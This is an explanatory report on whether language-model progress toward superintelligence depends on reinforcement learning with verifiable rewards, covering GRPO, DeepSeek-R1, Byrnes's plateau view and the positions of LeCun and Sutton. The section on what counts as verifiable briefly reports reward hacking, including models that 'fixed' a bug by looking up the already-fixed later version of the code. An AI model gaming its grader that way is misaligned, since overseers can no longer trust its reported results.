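# Does the path from language models to superintelligence depend on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards?

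## Language models, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and superintelligence

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network first trained to predict text. Since late 2024, the companies that build the leading models have added another long phase of training, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In this phase, the model attempts mathematics problems, programming tasks and other work that a computer can score, and an algorithm strengthens whatever led to good scores. Some researchers expect that more RLVR, on more kinds of task, will lead to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Others hold the "plateau view" that language models will stall well short of superintelligence. Much of the disagreement is about how heavily progress depends on RLVR and how much RLVR can achieve.

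The answer matters for forecasts because RLVR needs a way to score a model's outputs. A program can check in seconds whether code passes its tests, but not whether a corporate strategy was wise or a new field of research was worth opening. If the recent gains of language models come mainly from RLVR and stay close to the kinds of task that a computer can score, forecasters would be wrong to extrapolate from competition mathematics to running a laboratory. If the gains extend to other work, or if developers find ways to score nearly everything, that extrapolation may be reasonable. The same uncertainty applies to predictions of transformative AI, meaning AI that would radically change the world, whether or not it is superintelligent.

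### Pretraining and base models

Training starts with pretraining, in which the network processes a very large body of text and predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) at each point. An algorithm then adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, to make the actual next token slightly more probable. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek pretrained DeepSeek-V3-Base, a network with 671 billion weights, on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

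Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, gives the example of a base model that continues "What is the capital of France?" with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy. Another base model, Llama 3.1 405B, was given the start of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It correctly produced George W. Bush's name, then continued with text resembling a web page, including an executive order, a deadline in a gambling law and some facts about the calendar year 2009.

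At first, developers turned base models into assistants in two steps. The first was supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on examples of good answers. The second was reinforcement learning (RL), in which a system tries actions and an algorithm adjusts it towards those that earned more reward. For this step, developers initially used RL from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, developers train a second network (a "reward model") to predict which answer people will prefer, and RL pushes the language model towards answers that the reward model rates highly. Lambert describes the effect of RLHF as mostly stylistic, with a smaller gain in capability.

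### How RLVR works

*Tulu 3* (2024), a report on openly documented training methods, introduced the name RLVR. The method replaces the reward model in RLHF with a function that checks whether the answer is correct. A correct answer earned 10 points and any other answer earned none. The training set held about 30,000 prompts, consisting of mathematics problems and instructions where a program could check whether the model had complied. The first gains were modest; for example, the smallest model rose from 84.3% to 87.6% on a test of grade-school mathematics.

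The procedure that became common in the following year runs like this:

1. Take a problem for which there is some way of checking the answer.
2. Have the model write several answers, each with its reasoning. The model picks tokens partly at random, so the answers differ.
3. Score each answer with a grader.
4. Adjust the weights so that the answers that beat the group's average become more probable and the others less so. Then move on to new problems with the slightly altered model.

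The best-known version is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which was used to train DeepSeek-R1. GRPO calculates an "advantage" for each answer by subtracting the group's mean reward from the answer's reward and dividing the result by the group's standard deviation (a measure of how spread out the rewards are). Training makes an answer more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative, with a stronger adjustment the further the advantage is from zero.

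Suppose the model writes 8 answers to an algebra problem and 2 are right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 2/8, or 0.25, and the standard deviation is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.433. Each right answer then has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong answer has an advantage of (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, about −0.58. The two larger positive advantages balance the six smaller negative ones. The standard deviation here follows the formula in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), which averages the squared deviations over all 8 answers. Dividing by 7 instead, as statisticians often do with samples, would make the advantages slightly smaller.

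| Right answers out of 8 | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | no signal |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | no signal | – |

The method reinforces a correct answer most strongly when the other seven attempts fail, so a rare success has a large effect on training. It is crude because it assigns one advantage to the whole answer, so it also reinforces any pointless detour in a correct solution. It separates useful steps from useless ones only over many problems. To keep training stable, the method caps how far a single update can usefully shift any probability and penalises the model for drifting too far from a reference copy.

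### Why it needs some initial success

The top row of the table matters most for the larger question. If all 8 answers are wrong, the mean and standard deviation are both 0. Every answer's reward equals the mean, so the group doesn't change the weights. The same is true if all 8 answers are right. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calls these "silent groups".

*DAPO* (2025) proposed working around unanimous groups by discarding them and sampling more problems until the batch holds only groups with mixed results. Generating the discarded answers still uses computation, as the practical guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) points out. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates that a model that solves a problem with probability p needs on average 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1 attempts to produce at least one success and one failure. That is about 10 attempts at a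 success rate of 10%, about 100 at 1% and about 1,000 at 0.1%. At a success rate of zero, no number of attempts is enough. Some variants of the method score answers against a fixed constant instead of the group's mean, so that a group of failures does produce an update. But because the group contains no right answer to reinforce, the update can only make those wrong answers less probable.

Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, gathered the views of 18 people at AI companies and at the startups that supply them with training tasks. Several wanted tasks that the model already solves 2–3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested mixing in some tasks with a 0% success rate, because they can become learnable once the model has improved on easier ones. So the model needs to solve only some of the tasks at the start, provided the harder ones are close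 enough in difficulty that progress on one makes the next learnable.

The foothold comes from pretraining. DeepSeek-V3-Base had read a great deal of mathematics and code, and *DeepSeek-R1* credits that reading with the model's ability to produce plausible candidate solutions for RL to select from. (Whether RL then adds abilities that the base model lacked altogether is a matter for controlled experiments.)

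### DeepSeek-R1 and the turn of 2025

According to Willison (2025), a programmer who reviews the field every December, OpenAI started the shift in September 2024 with a model called o1. Outsiders had no training method they could study until DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025.

DeepSeek first trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying RL directly to the base model, without supervised fine-tuning or any demonstrations of how to reason. At each of the 10,400 training steps, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million answers. It was rewarded for correct results (a final answer that matched the key, or code that passed its tests) and for separating its reasoning from its answer in the required format.

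During the RL run, the accuracy of DeepSeek's model on the 2024 AIME, a US high school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. On the hardest tier of another set of mathematics problems, it rose from about 55% to about 90%. The answers also grew much longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent as the model began to recheck its own work. The run took 101,000 GPU-hours, which DeepSeek priced at $202,000. That figure excludes pretraining the base model, without which the run would have made no progress.

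R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek trained the released model, DeepSeek-R1, in more stages. It started with a few thousand worked examples in a readable style, followed by a round of RL. It then fine-tuned on about 800,000 samples, most of them correct solutions produced by the model from that RL round, and finished with a second round of RL that also covered helpfulness and safety. R1's gains over DeepSeek-V3, the company's ordinary assistant built on the same base, were largest on tasks that are quick to grade. The AIME score rose from 39.2% to 79.8%, while the score on SWE-bench Verified, a test that uses real software bugs, rose only from 42.0% to 49.2%. DeepSeek attributed the smaller gain to having done little RL on software tasks, which take a long time to grade. The comparison isn't clean, because the two models also differ in their fine-tuning,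 and the scores are now dated.

By the end of 2025, RLVR was standard practice. In *2025 LLM Year in Review*, OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy (2025) called it the "de facto new major stage" of training, after pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and RLHF. By his account, supervised fine-tuning and RLHF were short stages, but RLVR could run for much longer before it stopped producing gains, and it took up computation that the labs had meant for pretraining. Models stayed about the same size while the RL runs grew. He wrote that the models worked out problem-solving strategies that developers could hardly have written down for them, because nobody knew in advance which strategies would suit a language model. He also observed that abilities "spike" around tasks that a computer can check, which makes performance uneven.

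Karpathy also pointed out that this training made it possible to adjust a model's performance by changing its inference compute, the computation it uses to answer rather than to train. A model that has learned to reason at length can do better by reasoning for longer. A simpler method is to have the model answer each question many times and take the most common answer. When DeepSeek did this with R1-Zero on AIME questions, accuracy rose from 77.9% to 86.7% with no further training.

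The RL stages have kept growing since. In the September 2026 edition of his textbook, Lambert calls RL "a load-bearing component of frontier model training". Several developers now train specialist models, each with extensive RL in its own domain, and then merge their skills into one model. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 draws on nine specialists, and DeepSeek V4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra each draw on more than ten.

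All of this happens before release. A model in use can draw on the information in its input, which researchers call in-context learning, but its weights don't change. Continual learning means updating the weights during use so that the model keeps learning, much as an employee gets better at a job over months of doing it.

### What counts as verifiable

RLVR trains models in RL environments. In this report, an environment consists of a task, the setting in which the model attempts it, and the grader that scores the attempt. In one of Barber and Denain's examples, the setting is a code repository with a bug, and the grader runs the tests. In another, the setting is a copy of a travel-booking site, the task is to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for certain dates, and the grader checks which listing the model picked. The first environments covered mathematics and code. Environments for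 office work, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records, were a fast-growing category when Barber and Denain wrote.

In the narrow sense of RLVR, the grader is a program that applies a fixed rule: a test suite, an answer key, or a proof checker, which is software that confirms every step of a formally written proof. *Tulu 3* introduced the term in this sense. Such graders have limits even in mathematics. DeepSeek left proofs out of R1's training data because it was too hard to determine whether they were correct, and kept to problems that end in a number, an expression or an equation. Graders for code are limited too, because many programs will pass a given set of tests, and passing doesn't show which of them a good engineer would want to maintain.

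People also use the term more broadly, for RL on any task where something scores the outcome, including another language model that grades the work against a rubric (a written list of criteria). Rubrics make it possible to use RL on reports, slides and research plans, but the grader makes mistakes, and RL is very good at finding them. The result is known as reward hacking, which NIST, the US government's standards institute, describes as a model converging on an unintended solution that scores well. DeepSeek encountered this while training R1. Under a learned reward model for helpfulness, the reward kept rising while performance on programming contests fell, and the company limited that kind of reward to the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final round of RL. Fixed rules don't fully prevent reward hacking either. One person who spoke to Barber and Denain described models that "fixed" a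 bug by looking up the later version of the code in which humans had already fixed it.

RL on human preferences differs from both, at least in principle. Its reward represents which answer people would prefer, and people can prefer a wrong answer. A rubric is supposed to measure whether the work meets the task's requirements. In practice the distinction is blurry, because a language model may do the judging in either case, and with a vague rubric, its score is close to a preference rating.

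The claim that progress depends on RLVR has a narrow and a broad reading, which lead to different forecasts. *DeepSeek-R1* predicted that machines trained this way would surpass humans on any task that a verifier can effectively evaluate, however hard the task is for people, but it called scaling RL an open challenge for tasks without a reliable grader. On the narrow reading, those tasks make up most of what people do for a living. On the broad reading, they are the tasks that language models cannot yet judge well, and this set can shrink as the models that do the judging improve.

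## What the plateau view says and what it has to claim

The plateau view is older than RLVR. Steven Byrnes (2023), who works on making brain-like AI safe, defined it in *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, posted on the forum LessWrong a few weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. He thought people were conflating the belief that AI may kill everyone with the belief that this AI will be a language model. He takes the danger very seriously but doubts that it will come from a language model.

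Byrnes considered it obvious that transformative AI would arrive eventually, and he asked what kind of algorithm it would use. He sorted the possibilities into six categories, from the language models of the time to systems quite unlike them:

| Category | Kind of system | How likely Byrnes thought it in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | LLMs, with A closest to simply making existing models larger | Unlikely, mainly for theoretical reasons |
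| C | Systems that resemble LLMs or include them | Unlikely, though he was nervous about ruling it out |
| D | Other systems that use deep neural networks | Less likely than E |
| E | Systems that use something else, such as networks more like the brain's | Most likely |
| F | Whatever remains | Negligible |

By his definition, an "LLM plateau-ist" expects A and B, and usually C, to stop improving before they reach the level of transformative AI. A weekly digest, *Summaries of top forum posts (24th − 30th April 2023)* (2023), reduced the categories to three: an LLM, something similar to an LLM or involving one, and a quite different algorithm. In these terms, all plateau-ists expect plain LLMs to fall short of transformative AI, and most expect the same of the close relatives.

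In a footnote, Byrnes offered a weaker version of the claim, in which progress may merely slow so much that another approach reaches transformative AI first. This is easier to defend than a permanent ceiling, because someone who holds it could accept that language models would eventually get there with enough decades and money.

Byrnes also distinguished two kinds of reason for holding the view. Some doubters have a theory of what transformative AI must be able to do, and think language models are the wrong kind of system to do it. Others are not very impressed by existing models. They accept that later models will be better, but they have extrapolated the trend and expect the world to run out of data or computing power before models become transformative. The distinction matters because different evidence counts against each reason. A more efficient training method, or a large new supply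 of training tasks, weakens the extrapolation but not the theory. A single model that does something the theory rules out is evidence against the theory, however much data and computing power it took to train.

Byrnes counted himself among the theorists but declined to argue the case. He thought that if he was right about what language models lack, publishing his argument might help someone build it sooner.

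In the comments, Byrnes did mention one item on his list, which was that RL plays a much more central part in the brain than it did in the language models of 2023. He had come to believe that AI would need RL to become dangerous, and he didn't count RLHF because it was only a fine-tuning step. He also said that language models had largely succeeded by giving up on RL, which researchers couldn't get to work well. That was fair at the time, but this deficiency, at least, has shrunk since the rise of RLVR. It was one of many on his list, though, and a language model's RL ends before release, while a brain goes on learning by reinforcement throughout life.

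Byrnes didn't find the view reassuring. He wrote that he would be slightly less worried if he thought scaled-up LLMs were enough, since he expects the alternative to rely more on RL, which he considers the more dangerous way to train an AI. He complained about writers who treat "it won't be a language model" as if it meant "it won't be dangerous". One example was an essay by Venkatesh Rao, which concluded that a powerful AI agent would need a robot body. If so, Byrnes replied, people will build AIs with robot bodies, and the discussion should be about those. He was confident that transformative AI would not arrive in 2023 and fairly confident about 2024, but increasingly unsure about later years, because 10 or 20 years is long enough to invent and scale up a new technique.

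### The correction of June 2026

In June 2026, Byrnes added a note to the top of the post saying that he basically stood by it but regretted the word "plateau", which he called the product of "sloppy thinking". His counterexample was chess engines, which show no sign of leveling off but are still not going to take over the world. Stockfish 18 (2026) easily beats Stockfish 17 (2024), which easily beats Stockfish 16 (2023).

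What he should have said, he wrote, is that language models may or may not keep improving at some things but will always be bad at certain others, and that those others are important enough to keep the models from ever becoming transformative. He added that one could still defend the word "plateau" in a limited sense, and gave the example of a test made up half of chess puzzles and half of sports trivia. With some invented scores, it works like this:

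| Chess engine | Score on chess half | Score on trivia half | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 40% | 0% | 20% |
| Version 2 | 80% | 0% | 40% |
| Version 3 | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Version 4, which beats version 3 | 100% | 0% | 50% |

The chess engines stopped improving with version 3 on the measure in the last column, but they kept improving in games against each other.

The same is true of averages over many AI benchmarks. An average may rise entirely because of the equivalent of the chess half, and it may stay flat because models do very badly on the remaining questions or only because those questions are badly written. To learn anything about the corrected view, one has to look separately at the abilities that doubters expect models to keep lacking.

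Someone therefore has to name those abilities before the results come in. Otherwise, every new success can be dismissed as another case like chess, and no result could count against the view. This is the main drawback of the correction. In 2023, a reader could reasonably have taken several years of rapid progress as evidence that Byrnes was wrong. After the correction, rapid progress is evidence against him only if it includes those abilities, and he has been reluctant to list them in full.

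The comparison with chess engines explains the logic of the view, but it is weak evidence that the same is true of language models. Stockfish is trained only on chess and can't read a trivia question. A language model is trained on text about nearly every subject, will attempt any task put into words, and often gets part of it right. If its score on the "trivia" half rose by just two points a year, the argument would be about speed, and only the weaker claim about a race would remain.

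Like Byrnes, *A Bear Case* does not forecast that pretraining will "plateau, as such". This set of predictions, from the time of Claude 3.7 and GPT-4.5, expects progress to continue but holds that none of the known ways of improving models is enough for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the general intellectual abilities of a human.

### What "LLM" means in 2026

When Byrnes announced his correction on LessWrong, a commenter objected that the word "plateau" wasn't the only source of confusion. Whenever Byrnes wrote that LLMs would never take over the world, the commenter had to work out whether he meant base models or base models plus an enormous number of diverse RL environments. The commenter argued that nobody should care whether LLMs "in their original form" can scale to AGI, since companies are plainly adding RL. The commenter was thinking particularly of environments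 that require conceptual reasoning over long periods, which they believed most LLM optimists hadn't yet thought through.

The commenter had the impression that RL makes up about 20% of the computation used to train current models, and imagined a future in which it makes up 80% or 95%. These were guesses, and the commenter invited correction. If a developer now spends 80 units of computation on pretraining and 20 on RL, and pretraining stays the same, RL would have to grow 16-fold, to 320 units, to reach an 80% share. It would have to grow 76-fold, to 1,520 units, to reach 95%. The commenter saw the main obstacle as building enough suitable environments, which has little to do with language models as such.

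Byrnes answered that the two of them mostly agreed about terms. He thought it self-evident that anyone talking in 2026 about future LLM progress is including more and better RLVR, along with more pretraining data, larger networks and more inference compute. But he did not expect the right kind and number of RLVR environments to produce language models that can take over the world, and he was confident that the other well-known doubters didn't either.

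He also acknowledged that he has never published a full case that language models won't become superintelligent, even with RLVR and everything else included, and doesn't plan to. He has written about parts of it in scattered posts and comments. He has sounded less certain in the past than the "always" in the corrected wording suggests, describing himself as expecting a plateau but adding a shrug and a "who knows". So his statement helps establish what the view is, but it isn't an argument that the view is true.

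Other replies in the thread fell between his position and the commenter's. One participant also doubted that language models plus more RL would scale to AGI, but thought that one more breakthrough might be enough and that companies would get there quickly. Another shared Byrnes's low opinion of language models as researchers, but only for the models of 2026. This person saw a fairly smooth path from current designs to dangerous ones, which companies could follow over several years.

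### Two readings of a "pure" language model

The view that "pure" language models will stall therefore has two readings. In the first, a pure language model has had pretraining and perhaps some light fine-tuning, but no substantial RL. In the second, it has had all the RL that anyone can give it, and "pure" means only that developers haven't added a fundamentally different learning algorithm.

A commenter on the 2023 post had already asked for something like this distinction, listing three claims that people tended to merge: that the existing setup would never reach AGI however large it became, that a transformer (the kind of network behind today's language models) would never do so if it learned only from the language-modeling objective, and that a language model would never do so as long as it was a transformer. Someone who accepts the second claim can still believe that the same network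 would reach AGI with a different objective, such as RLVR.

The claim about models without RL may well be true, but no leading laboratory now builds its flagship model that way, so the claim has little bearing on what these companies will produce. It matters mainly for judging the role of RLVR. If base models would have stalled and RL restored their progress, then progress depends heavily on RL, and the limits of RL matter a great deal. But we could not infer those limits from the stall.

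Byrnes defends the claim about models with all available RL, and the commenter rejects it. This claim, too, is impossible to test unless it specifies what counts as a language model. Suppose a company gives a language model a way to keep learning from its work by changing its own weights. If that system became superintelligent, a doubter could say it was no longer a language model, while an optimist could say it obviously was. It might belong in category C of Byrnes's old diagram, the category he was least sure about, but he now considers the diagram too outdated for discussing RLVR.

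A reasonable boundary includes only models built the way companies build them now, with weights that stay fixed after release. Such a model can reason at length, use tools, take notes and work alongside copies of itself, but continual learning is excluded. If a doubter uses this boundary and turns out to be wrong, everyone would recognize it.

### The four premises

To get from "language models lack something" to "language models will not become superintelligent", and from there to any comfort about timing, a doubter needs four premises:

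1. Some ability stays out of reach of language models under any feasible pretraining and RL.
2. Superintelligence needs that ability.
3. Speed, large numbers of copies, tools and long contexts cannot replace it.
4. Language models without the ability will not invent a system that has it, or make the invention come much sooner.

Premises 1 to 3 together imply that no language model will become superintelligent. With premise 4, a doubter can also claim that language models will do little or nothing to speed up the arrival of superintelligence.

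The argument is only as strong as its premises taken together. Suppose a doubter gives premise 1 a probability of 80%, and gives each later premise 80% if the earlier ones are true. The probability that premises 1 to 3 are all true is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. Adding premise 4 lowers it to about 41%. The conclusions could still be true for reasons outside this argument, for example because investors stop paying for larger models.

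The first premise is that language models lack an ability that no feasible training could give them. Without this premise, they might still gain the ability later, and the view would only forecast a delay. The word "feasible" lets the view include doubters who expect data or computing power to run out. They only need to show that there won't be enough of either to produce the ability, not that training could never produce it.

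RLVR needs an occasional success, which suggests one way premise 1 could be true. Suppose the task is a research project that takes the model a day, and the model succeeds once in a million attempts. One success would then take about 2,700 years of work, or one year for 2,700 copies working in parallel. So premise 1 requires that no series of easier tasks leads up to the ability, or that nobody can build one, perhaps because the intermediate tasks have no reliable grader.

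The clearest evidence against this premise would come from a test that doubters had agreed to in advance. They would name the ability and some tasks that require it, and developers would train a model without those tasks and then test it on them. One convincing success would be enough to refute the premise that the ability stays out of reach. A failure would be much weaker evidence for the premise, since a larger run or better environments might have succeeded. A series of failures, with no improvement as the amount of RL grows tenfold and then a hundredfold, would be more persuasive.

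**Premise 2 is that superintelligence needs the missing ability.** The definition of superintelligence covers only *nearly* all cognitive work, so an AI that always stayed bad at sports trivia could still qualify. The missing ability therefore has to be one that a large share of important work depends on. If premise 2 is false, doubters could be entirely right about what language models lack, and a language model could still become superintelligent.

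How demanding the premise is depends on the threshold. Byrnes's 2023 definition was about transformative AI, which might fall well short of superintelligence, and AI may not need every ability that superintelligence needs in order to radically change the world. One commenter on his post believed that language models would never be generally intelligent but would certainly be transformative. In the 2026 exchange, the commenter who had raised RL environments fully agreed that a new paradigm would arrive before "overwhelming superintelligence". The disagreement was over whether one had to come before AI that can do all the reasoning humans can. Taking over the world is another threshold, and Byrnes allows that language models might do it without being superintelligent, though he would bet against it.

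Premise 2 would be in doubt if models outperformed the best people in most fields, including research and management, but still failed the tests of the missing ability.

**Premise 3: no substitute for it.** People who lack one ability often get by on another, and language models can fall back on speed and on running many copies at once. Suppose a piece of research takes 50 times as much work without the missing ability, because the model must search through possibilities that a gifted person would skip. A model that works 100 times as fast as a person will still finish in half the time. If the research takes 1,000 times as much work, one such model will need 10 times as long as the person, but 1,000 copies will need only a hundredth of the person's time if the search divides neatly among them. A doubter must therefore claim that the handicap is far larger than this, or that no amount of searching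 can overcome it.

Working fast helps a model with what it already knows how to do, but it may not help the model learn deep new skills sooner. If such a skill requires a change to the weights, the model will acquire it only when its developer trains the next version, weeks or months later. A long context might get around this by letting the model keep notes on what it has learned. Whether notes can substitute for changed weights is the central issue in the theoretical case for continual learning, which Byrnes has argued at length.

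If premise 3 is false, a large, well-equipped group of models may be superintelligent even if no single model has the ability. To test this, researchers could keep a model's weights fixed, give it more time, more copies and better notes, and see whether its results on the chosen tasks keep improving. Results that level off early would support the doubters. If the results keep improving, researchers could then remove the aids. A collapse in performance would indicate that the aids had been substituting for the ability, which would count against premise 3. If performance held up, the tasks probably never needed the ability, and the doubters would have to reconsider premise 2.

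**Premise 4 is that language models won't help build their successor.** Someone could accept the first three premises and still expect superintelligence soon. In 2023, one commenter on Byrnes's post predicted that language models would plateau, but only after they had become good enough to help create something better. The commenter imagined an automated process that tries millions of ideas while drawing on all the published code and papers, and couldn't see how it would fail to stumble on the missing algorithm. The process would need a way to recognize a good result, but not deep insight. Evolution produced the human brain without any insight, although it took a very long time.

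Byrnes gave much the same answer in 2023 and 2026. He compares language models to tools that researchers already use, such as PyTorch and GitHub. He thinks language models are, and always will be, worse than humans at the kind of research that leads to a new AI paradigm. He doesn't think their effect will be like multiplying the number or quality of researchers.

But even a poor researcher can save a good one a lot of time. Suppose that the new paradigm is 10 years of ordinary research away, and that language models take over the programming, the experiments and everything else that isn't conceptual. If the models do those tasks instantly, 5 years remain if the tasks account for half of the 10 years, and 1 year remains if they account for 90%. So Byrnes has to be right both that language models will never have the crucial idea and that people spend most of the total time waiting for such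 ideas.

Language models could also affect the date without doing any research. In 2023, Byrnes thought that a proposed pause in training larger models would probably be counterproductive if transformative AI was going to come from outside categories A to C, because it might push researchers towards better algorithms, from which large training runs might be distracting them. But he noted that profits from language models may pay for more research of every kind. They also pay for data centers, which would let a company test a new algorithm and scale it up quickly. A doubter who wants to conclude that superintelligence is far off has to consider this money and hardware as well as the models' own labor.

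The clearest sign that premise 4 is false would be a language model inventing a new learning algorithm that supplied the missing ability. Earlier evidence could come from measuring how much language models speed up research groups that are looking for new algorithms, not just improving existing ones.

Even if premise 4 holds, it offers limited comfort, because a doubter must still estimate how long people will take to find the new paradigm by themselves. In 2026 Byrnes estimated that this would probably take 5 to 25 years, but allowed that it could take less or more time. He referred readers to *Foom & Doom 1*, his 2025 post on scenarios in which a small team's system goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or months, using very little computing power. In 2023 he had argued that, with better algorithms, a system no larger than GPT-4 would be plenty for transformative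 AI. If that is right, a slowdown in language model progress would be poor evidence that superintelligence is far away.

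## Which researchers doubt language models, and on what grounds

In his 2026 exchange on LessWrong, Byrnes said he was confident that Yann LeCun, Richard Sutton, Melanie Mitchell and Gary Marcus, whom he called his "strange bedfellows", would share his doubts about language models, even if they were trained in the right RLVR environments. All four said in 2026 that language models fall well short of human intelligence, but they give different reasons. Their arguments are mostly about language models in general, and RLVR is a minor part of them.

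### LeCun and world models

LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025 and shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning. He now chairs AMI Labs, which raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 to build an alternative to language models. According to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026), he considers much of Silicon Valley "LLM-pilled", meaning too sure that larger language models will lead to human-like intelligence.

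Yann LeCun thinks language models learn to predict the wrong thing. A language model can give a probability to every token in its vocabulary because the vocabulary is finite. But if a camera films a cup sliding off a table, the cup could break in countless ways, each with its own pattern of pixels, and no model can list them all. He made this argument in a debate with Adam Brown of Google DeepMind, which The Decoder's *The case against predicting tokens to build AGI* describes. LeCun said that 20 years of attempts to learn how the world works by predicting video pixel by pixel had failed.

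His alternative is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA). One network compresses what a camera has recorded into a numerical summary, and another predicts the summary of what comes next. Training compares the predicted summary with the actual one rather than comparing pixels, so the summary can record that a cup broke without recording the position of every shard. Developers have to prevent the first network from giving everything the same summary, which would be perfectly predictable but useless.

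LeCun wants to use JEPA to build world models, which predict the results of possible actions. A robot with a good world model could simulate several movements and carry out the one with the best predicted result. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes an early example in which a robot running Meta's V-JEPA 2 followed commands to move objects it had never seen before. So far, this kind of planning works only for fairly short, specific tasks.

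LeCun also argues that people learn from far less text. A large language model may train on 30 trillion words, which would take a person half a million years to read. LeCun estimates that a four-year-old, who has read almost nothing, has taken in about as much data through the eyes, some 10^14 bytes. The Decoder gives the rate as 20 megabytes per second. At that rate, a child would take in 10^14 bytes in about 1,400 waking hours, or four months, and closer to 10^15 bytes by the age of four. The comparison is loose whichever figure is right, because most of what the eye receives repeats what it received a moment earlier, and children born blind also learn to reason. LeCun's stronger point is that children learn about gravity and the permanence of objects within months.

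The implications of LeCun's argument for RLVR are unclear, because RLVR rewards a model for results, and an objection to predicting tokens doesn't settle what a model can learn afterwards. LeCun also doesn't oppose learning by trial and error. Transformer describes his plan as including a second system that acts, learns from the consequences and applies the lessons to new situations. Someone who accepts his argument might expect RL on text and code to leave a model ignorant of the physical world, but that is an inference from his position.

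He has also stated his conclusion more firmly at some times than at others. At a conference in June 2026, he allowed that better language models could be one path, but "kind of a slow way". That resembles the weaker plateau view, in which another approach reaches superintelligence first. In September, he told students at Sciences Po in Paris that language models were not a viable path to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine”* (2026).

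LeCun's best-known recent statement came two months later, after an Anthropic mathematician announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, produced with the company's model Claude. Elon Musk posted on November 22 that superintelligence had arrived. He didn't say which model he meant or give specific evidence, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026). LeCun replied that this was "a rather strange kind of superintelligence" (NDTV, 2026). He pointed out that there is still no level-5 autonomous driving, in which a car drives without human help in all conditions. He wrote that most 17-year-olds can learn to drive in 20 hours of practice, while companies have billions of hours of training data. He added that no robot can come close to what an 8-year-old can do without prior training.

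One user replied that the 17-year-old has had 17 years of training. This is a fair point, since a language model also starts RL with much prior learning, and a proper comparison would count the practice each needs after that prior learning. Another user pointed out that driverless cars already carry passengers, though these cars fall short of level 5.

The reply is also weak evidence about language models in particular. Waymo's driving system is not a language model, so the amount of data it needs shows that AI in general is slow to learn physical skills. Superintelligence also concerns cognitive work, so a system that can't drive might still qualify. LeCun's argument therefore requires the further claim that the same deficiency would hold a model back in science or management. World-model advocates suspect that it would, because they think a better grasp of cause and effect would help with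 long projects of any kind, including office work.

LeCun doesn't expect language models to endanger humanity. At Sciences Po, he dismissed warnings from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as partly an attempt to look ethical. He thinks that only AI that surpasses people could cause the dangers Amodei describes, and that such AI will probably come, but not within three years. His reassurance therefore doesn't cover the systems he is trying to build, as Alliancy also noted. Byrnes also expects the next paradigm to matter more than language models, but it alarms him.

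### Sutton and learning from experience

Sutton helped found modern reinforcement learning and is unlikely to oppose it. He objects that language models stop learning once they are deployed. In July 2026, he and his former student Khurram Javed launched the company Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* quotes him as calling current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" and in need of fundamentally new ideas.

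The two explained their position in *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a Sequoia Capital podcast interview. When an interviewer suggested that chatbots already learn in context and by storing memories about their users, Sutton answered, "Their weights never change." He found it strange that anyone would expect PhD-level expertise from something that no longer learns. Javed said he accepted any amount of pretraining, as well as further training before release, and objected only to stopping there.

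Their main argument is the "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is far more complex than any agent, if only because it contains many other agents. An agent's knowledge can therefore only be a rough approximation, and the best one depends on the part of the world the agent is in. It has to adjust when it starts a new job or meets a new person. No amount of training beforehand can cover every case.

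For the same reason, Sutton calls synthetic data "a big mistake". Javed gave the example of a drone that navigates by echolocation. To generate suitable training data, engineers would first have to work out what the drone needs to know, which wouldn't be necessary if it could learn from its own flights. When the interviewer objected that some self-driving car companies train mainly in simulation, Javed replied that teams of engineers had to keep correcting the simulator whenever it didn't match real roads.

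Sutton and Javed were discussing synthetic data and simulators, but a similar argument applies to RL environments, which someone has to build. If only people can build them well, human labor limits what models can learn through RLVR. That limit is much looser if models can increasingly build and check environments themselves, although Sutton could still object that a simulated office differs from a real one.

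Sutton gave another reason in June 2026, according to The Decoder. He said generative AI imitates well but can't evaluate its own outputs, so it is incapable of real discovery. RLVR partly addresses this objection, because a grader evaluates the outputs during training, and a model can go on using a proof checker after release. In the Sequoia interview, Sutton treated mathematics as a special case because, as in board games, the rules are known and a machine can work out what each step leads to. He said the unsolved problem is learning how some part of the world works and then planning with that knowledge, and that there were no instances of this in AI. That claim is too strong, since DeepMind's MuZero learned to predict how games would unfold and used its predictions to choose moves. Javed narrowed the claim to systems that discover their own abstractions.

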